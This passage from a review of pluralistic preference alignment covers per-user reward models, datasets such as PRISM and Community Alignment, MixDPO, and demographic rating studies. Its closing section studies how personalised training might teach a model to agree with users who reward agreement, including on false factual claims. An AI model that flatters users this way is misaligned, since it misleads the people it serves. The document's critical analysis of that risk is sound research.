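Wang and colleagues thus show that one model can hold conflicting preferences and follow whichever one the input states, which is what steerable pluralistic alignment aims for. They also had GPT-4o rate free-text answers from 1 to 10. PFT raised the 3-billion-parameter model's scores from 6.5 to 7.5 for one side and from 8.4 to 8.6 for the other. But the developer has to know each preference and describe it correctly. A devout user's preference for a religious reply is harder to describe fully than a preference for caution.

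### Preferences about length and style

If nobody states the preferences, a developer can try to infer them from each rater's choices. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters made 971 comparisons in all and followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

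The baseline was one reward model fitted to the pooled choices. The alternative sorted raters into three clusters by the meaning and length of the answers they chose, then fitted a separate reward model to each cluster. On choices by raters held out of training, the pooled model was right 46.9% of the time and the separate models 67.9%. Accuracy by group ranged from 40.3% to 56.2% for the pooled model and from 63.5% to 73.1% for the separate models.

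Gopinadh and colleagues interpret this as a majority dominating two minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so no group was a majority. The pooled model also did no better than guessing overall, which suggests the conflicting choices mostly cancelled out. The small dataset may also have weakened the model, which had 768 input features and only about 730 training comparisons. The researchers don't explain how they assigned held-out raters to clusters. If they used the same choices the reward models had to predict, the improvement is overstated. They also didn't train a language model on any of the rewards.

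Whether labels cancel out doesn't depend on their subject, so this part of the result should carry over from length to religion. The clustering may not work as well for religion, because length is easy to measure and the researchers gave it to the clustering algorithm directly. Length also varies in almost any set of candidates, whereas religiousness often doesn't.

Constructed groups can also be more sharply divided than real ones. Liu and colleagues used each group's most common answer to represent all its members, though Democrats and Republicans had similar distributions of answers on many of the questions. Training only on those common answers turns a small difference between two mixed groups into complete opposition. Some real annotators would agree with the other group more often than with their own.

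## Evidence from people who disagree: keeping annotators and groups apart in training

Real annotators seldom divide as neatly as constructed groups, so a method that works on simulated raters may work less well with real people. Testing this requires choices from people who disagree, with a record of who made each choice. Few public datasets record this. *EpiPersona* (2026), a paper on modelling individual users, lists PRISM and Chatbot Arena (votes between competing chatbots' answers) among the few that contain several choices by the same identifiable person.

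### PRISM and Community Alignment

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples matched to the American and British censuses. Each annotator first completed a survey about their background and how they wanted language models to behave. They could choose any subject for some conversations, while others had to concern values or a controversy. The researchers gave no rules for what makes a response good, and they linked every rating to a pseudonymous profile.

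Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment in 2025 from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Most of its candidate responses came from NC sampling. The two datasets compare as follows:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
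| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written reasons | For whole conversations | For 44% of comparisons |

When each prompt has only one annotator, it is hard to tell whether people differ in their preferences or in the questions they ask. If devout annotators choose religious replies more often, they may prefer such replies more strongly, or they may ask more questions to which religion is relevant. When ten people judge the same candidates for the same prompt, only the people differ. Ten annotators are enough to reveal a broad split but too few to measure a small minority. If 5% of a population wants a religious reply, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does.

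Clustering and personalised methods need repeated choices from the same annotator, which Community Alignment provides. Its annotators also choose among four responses at a time, which can reveal divisions that a choice between two could hide.

### Where the overlap is missing

The shared prompts avoid the subjects most likely to divide people politically. Zhang and colleagues had Llama write these prompts, 1,146 of them in English, and told it to leave out politics, human rights, misinformation and health, among other topics. Annotators could raise politics themselves, since the instructions invited them to discuss something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics, but then each person was responding to a different question. Community Alignment therefore cannot show how the same ten people divide over four answers about immigration, though it can for topics such as travel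 itineraries.

The sample also differs from the one the researchers wanted, which would have matched people who use generative AI in each country by age, gender, ethnicity and education. Many of those invited did not take part. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. In India, 69% of annotators were men. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected subsets totalling 2,215 people that roughly match the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not also match education. Of all annotators, 77% in the United States and 82% in India had at least completed post-secondary education.

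Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but every annotator needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company managing the work wanted written reasons in English so it could check them. If English speakers in Brazil or India are more secular than people there who speak no English, the dataset understates the demand for traditional replies.

The researchers recorded annotators' political leaning but did not balance the sample by it. About 33% of the American annotators leaned left (roughly 220 people) and 17% leaned right (113). Only 1.7% of the Italians, or about nine people, called themselves very right-leaning, which is too few to learn that group's preferences.

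### Giving each person a reward

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, keep annotators apart without fitting a separate reward model to each one, which would take far more choices than most people make. Their method, low-rank reward modelling, assumes that everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = a_{i1}R_1(x,y) + a_{i2}R_2(x,y) + \dots + a_{iB}R_B(x,y)$$

The functions R₁ to R_B are shared by all users. The weights a belong to user i, cannot be negative and add up to 1. Training proceeds in three steps:

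1. Collect comparisons from many people, keeping a record of who made each one.
2. Fit the shared functions and everybody's weights together, so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry.
3. For a new user, keep the functions fixed and fit only the weights to a few choices.

The loss in step 2 averages over each person's comparisons and then adds up these averages, so an annotator who made 200 choices has no more influence than one who made 20.

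Suppose one reward function gives a religious reply to the grieving user a score of 2 and a secular reply 0, and a second function does the reverse. If a user puts weight a on the first function and 1 − a on the second, her reward gap in favour of the religious reply is 2a − 2(1 − a), or 4a − 2. A devout user with a weight of 0.9 has a gap of 1.6, so the model predicts that she will choose the religious reply 83% of the time. A secular user with a weight of 0.2 has a gap of −1.2, so the model predicts that she will choose it 23% of the time. A single pooled reward, fitted to equal numbers of both kinds of user, would predict 53% for each of them.

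A new user picks the religious reply in three of four such comparisons. The weight that best fits her choices is about 0.77, which predicts that she will pick that reply 75% of the time. If she had picked it only twice, the weight would have been 0.5. Four choices are enough for a first estimate, but one mistaken choice changes it considerably.

The shared functions may not correspond to a recognisable trait such as religion. In the simplest version, developers take an existing reward model, freeze everything but its last layer, and train that layer to produce B scores instead of one. If the frozen layers don't encode whether a reply is religious, no combination of the scores can reflect it. Like the clusters that EM finds, the functions may also capture length and tone instead of values. If devout annotators are only 2% of the training population, they have little influence on the functions,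 and a devout user who joins later could supply hundreds of choices and still not get a reward that reflects her faith.

To produce personalised replies, a developer still has to train a language model on these rewards. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained one model for each reward function and combined the models according to the user's weights, to avoid training a new one for every user.

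Other methods represent the user differently. In variational preference learning (VPL), a network condenses a person's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL places each user at an ideal point in a space of responses and calculates a response's reward from its distance to that point. Bose and colleagues argue that both methods need a lot of data from each person. Group preference optimisation (GPO) adapts a model to a group instead, and Bose and colleagues list it among the methods for restricted settings such as multiple-choice questions.

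### How much better are the predictions?

A pooled reward model predicts the choices of people outside its training data moderately well. *PEBS* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM annotators, and it correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. A version with half a billion parameters was only about three percentage points less accurate.

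Personalised methods improve on one another by similarly small amounts. *P-GenRM* (2026) compares its reward model with GPO, VPL, PAL and other methods on human choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. It reports an average gain over the best earlier method of 2.77% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99% for a 70-billion-parameter one. These are gains over other personalised methods, so they don't measure the advantage over a pooled model. The two clusters that Shashidhar and colleagues found gained at most about one percentage point over a pooled model.

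*P-GenRM* also calculates accuracy for each persona group and gives every group equal weight, so that common types of user don't dominate the result. Its score of 65.2% was the highest of the methods compared. Equal weighting is fairer to small groups than an ordinary average, but it can still hide very poor accuracy for one group.

It is unclear how much more accurate the models could become. People contradict themselves, so no model can predict every choice. Estimating the highest achievable accuracy would require asking some annotators the same question twice. If people repeated their choices only 70% of the time, a model with 65% accuracy could improve only slightly.

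A small average gain could also matter greatly to a minority. Suppose religion decides 5% of a devout user's choices and a pooled model mispredicts all of them. A personalised model that predicted them all correctly would be five percentage points more accurate for her. If devout users are 20% of the population, average accuracy would rise by only one point. On PRISM, the share may be below 5%, because the original candidate responses apparently often differ little in traditional versus secular-rational values. On such data, personalised methods probably learn more about style than about values.

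The amount of data per person matters too. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits rewards to 200 individual English-language users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, and 1,029 individual users of PRISM, with a median of 15 pairs each held back for testing. The paper warns that finding no effect in PRISM might reflect the small samples rather than the users' preferences. An accuracy of 64% measured on 15 independent pairs has a standard error of 12 percentage points. With 225 pairs, the standard error would be about 3 points, though pairs from the same four-way choice are not fully independent.

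Nearly all of this evidence concerns predictions about existing responses. Bose and colleagues note that users in a finished dataset aren't available to judge new ones. Researchers who test personalised writing therefore usually rely on judge models, which tend to favour common preferences. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that VPL's language experiments test only its reward model, and its experiments on adapting behaviour use simulated control tasks. Predicting well which reply a devout user will choose is necessary for writing her a better one, but not sufficient.

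### Training language models on Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues consider future work with Community Alignment the most meaningful test of NC sampling. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained language models on its English part, as well as on PRISM and HH-RLHF. They wanted to allow for people who hold the same preference with different strength. Ordinary DPO multiplies every reward gap by the same β. MixDPO draws β from a distribution p(β) and learns the shape of that distribution during training:

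$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\Big]$$

Here Δ is the implied reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses before multiplication by β. The researchers tried two families of distributions, log-normal and gamma, on two small models. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each model's answers to 425 test prompts with those of a model that had received only SFT on the same data. The win rates, in per cent, were:

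| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama 1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama 1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

MixDPO's gains were statistically significant only with Pythia, for both versions on PRISM and for the gamma version on Community Alignment. On HH-RLHF, the gamma version was significantly worse than DPO with both models. On Community Alignment, every kind of preference training left Pythia with a win rate below 50%, meaning the judge preferred the model trained only to imitate chosen responses. The judge had no information about the annotators, so these figures measure general appeal rather than fit with anybody's values.

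Imai and colleagues also calculated preference margins, which measure how much more probable the trained model makes a response a person chose than one they rejected. With ordinary DPO, the smaller educational groups tended to have lower margins in both PRISM and Community Alignment. On PRISM, MixDPO raised average margins across age, gender, education and employment. But average margins can rise because the model widens the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly, so higher margins don't prove that it ranks more of a group's pairs correctly.

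MixDPO can't represent opposed preferences. Every β is positive, so the model assumes that everyone agrees on which response is better and differs only in how consistently they choose it. The MixDPO paper acknowledges this limit. If 60% of annotators want the secular reply and 40% the religious one, the optimum still favours the secular reply. For the same average β, it does so slightly more than ordinary DPO, because σ flattens as the gap grows, so a larger gap is needed to reach 60% when β varies.

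These results also don't test NC sampling, because Community Alignment differs from PRISM in its annotators, prompts and date as well as its candidate responses, and any of these could cause a difference in results. A proper test would have the same people judge both temperature-sampled and NC-sampled responses to the same prompts, train a model on each set of choices, and then ask those people which model they prefer. The judge-labelled experiments are still the best evidence that NC sampling helps.

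### Feedback from men and women, liberals and conservatives

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained separate language models on ratings from different demographic groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. All the responses were to prompts related to gender. A model without safety training wrote them, so that participants would see some objectionable ones.

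Ratings of the same response on the five-point scale differed in 85% of cases, counting even a 4 and a 5 as different. In a regression that controlled for other characteristics, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages presumably describe odds, not average scores, because they come from a model of ordered categories.

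Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings for the groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

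These differences are consistent across models but small, and they don't show that conservative or Black raters produce worse models, because a single judge applied the same standard to all the answers. A conservative participant might find the model trained on conservatives' ratings more emotionally aware, but the researchers did not ask participants this.

Technical choices had larger effects than the raters' demographics did. Compared with an untrained model, DPO on toxicity ratings changed the toxicity score by the following amounts (lower is better):

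| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. But averaging did almost as well, and it does not preserve disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 have the same average as two 3s. Both methods retain how strongly people feel, whereas a majority vote discards minority ratings. The poor result for unanimous ratings is more simply explained by how few responses had them, which left the model little to learn from.

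The five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a yes-or-no version of the same ratings (−0.242 against −0.198), which again suggests that intensity is useful. When training targeted toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity eight times as much as GRPO. These results don't show that a minority's preferences survive pooling, because they measure only toxicity, not how well the model suits each group.

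### Does a group label predict what a person wants?

Critics of demographic methods object that people in the same category want different things, which is one reason Bose and colleagues learn weights for individuals. Ali and colleagues collected ratings that give the objection some support. They measured agreement about toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants.

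A real difference between groups can still predict individual preferences poorly. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer the religious reply. Two people from different groups would disagree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two people from the same group. Guessing each person's preference from their group would be right only 60% of the time. Predictions based on a person's own earlier choices could be much more accurate if their preferences are stable.

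Very high correlations between groups don't contradict this. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared the American audiences of 1.5 million advertisements on Meta's platforms with opinion surveys. Regions with similar audiences for advertisements also had similar opinions, with a correlation of 0.87. For groups defined by age and gender, the correlation was 0.65. Averaging over a region removes the variation between its residents, so a model could learn to rank regions accurately and still predict any one resident's opinions poorly. Advertisers also choose whom to target, so an audience reflects their guesses as well as people's interests.

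Communities that people join by choice might be more informative than demographic categories. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this idea with 6,919 Reddit communities. It gave 17 language models a description of a community and about four comments, and asked which comment the community's members preferred, as measured by votes. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models identified the most popular comment even less often when they had to estimate how opinion was distributed across all the comments.

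Accuracy fell in communities with few subscribers. Lin and Wei interpret this as a failure to represent niche cultures, and models have probably read less text from such communities. But the test itself may explain part of the decline. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, from which the researchers had to estimate the votes for and against. Comments in small communities usually have fewer votes, so chance is more likely to determine which one appears to be preferred. The models also received only descriptions, so the results don't show how well they could learn a small community's preferences through training.

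Group labels remain useful when a developer knows nothing else about a new user. A sensible method would start from the group's preferences and move towards the user's own as she makes more choices. With enough choices, the starting point would hardly matter.

### Training on political viewpoints

Group labels suit political parties well, because members choose a party for its positions. In Switzerland, 85% of candidates for national office have a profile on smartvote, a service that matches voters to candidates by comparing their answers to policy questions. Candidates answer yes or no to 30 or 75 questions and can explain their positions in comments.

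In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), Stammbach and colleagues used about 100,000 of these comments, covering some 200 questions from three national elections. They trained models to generate a comment from information about the candidate, so the models did not have to fit opposing positions into a single answer.

Politicians wrote the comments in their own words, so the range of views doesn't depend on what a language model generates, which is an advantage over most preference data. But candidates write for voters, so they have a reason to sound more united and more certain than their supporters are. A model that imitates a party's candidates well might therefore be a poor guide to what that party's voters want from an assistant.

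*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) also uses smartvote, with candidates from six Swiss parties who answered the same 60 questions. It adds the answers of German parties to the Wahl-O-Mat, a similar service for German elections. The tests are small, with only 12 Swiss questions and 30 German ones, so one answer changes a Swiss candidate's score by eight percentage points. The Christian Democrats answered yes to 60% of the German test questions, so a model that always agreed would score 60% for them without having learned any of their positions. With fixed answers, a model may also learn which option to pick rather than the opinion behind it, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

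### Would tailored answers reinforce people's views?

A model that learns what a group likes to hear might make people in that group more certain that they are right. This could happen if people reward replies that agree with them, personalised training then makes such replies more frequent, and reading them strengthens people's existing views.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorts the American annotators' comparisons in Community Alignment by the kind of claim the user had made, and reports how often annotators preferred the more or the less agreeable response. When the user had made a false factual claim, annotators preferred the more agreeable response 29% of the time and the less agreeable one 19%, with no difference in agreeableness in the rest. For contested claims about the users themselves, they preferred the more agreeable response only 20% of the time and the less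 agreeable one 35%. For claims based on religion or values, the two figures were almost equal, at 17% and 18%.

So these annotators didn't generally reward agreement with their religious or moral views. But the last result rests on only 138 pairs, which probably come from about 46 choices, since each choice among four responses produces three pairs. An even balance across a population could also hide a split between people who always want agreement and people who prefer a challenge. A pooled model would average the two groups, but a personalised one would learn to agree with the people who want agreement.

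Preference data can't show whether reading such replies changes what people believe. Testing this would require randomly assigning users to a tailored or a general assistant and measuring their views before and some months afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues on setting bounds to personalisation. One such bound would let the assistant tailor the comfort it offers but not the facts it gives. It could offer a devout user a prayer when she is grieving, and still correct her if she believed that prayer would make her medicine unnecessary.
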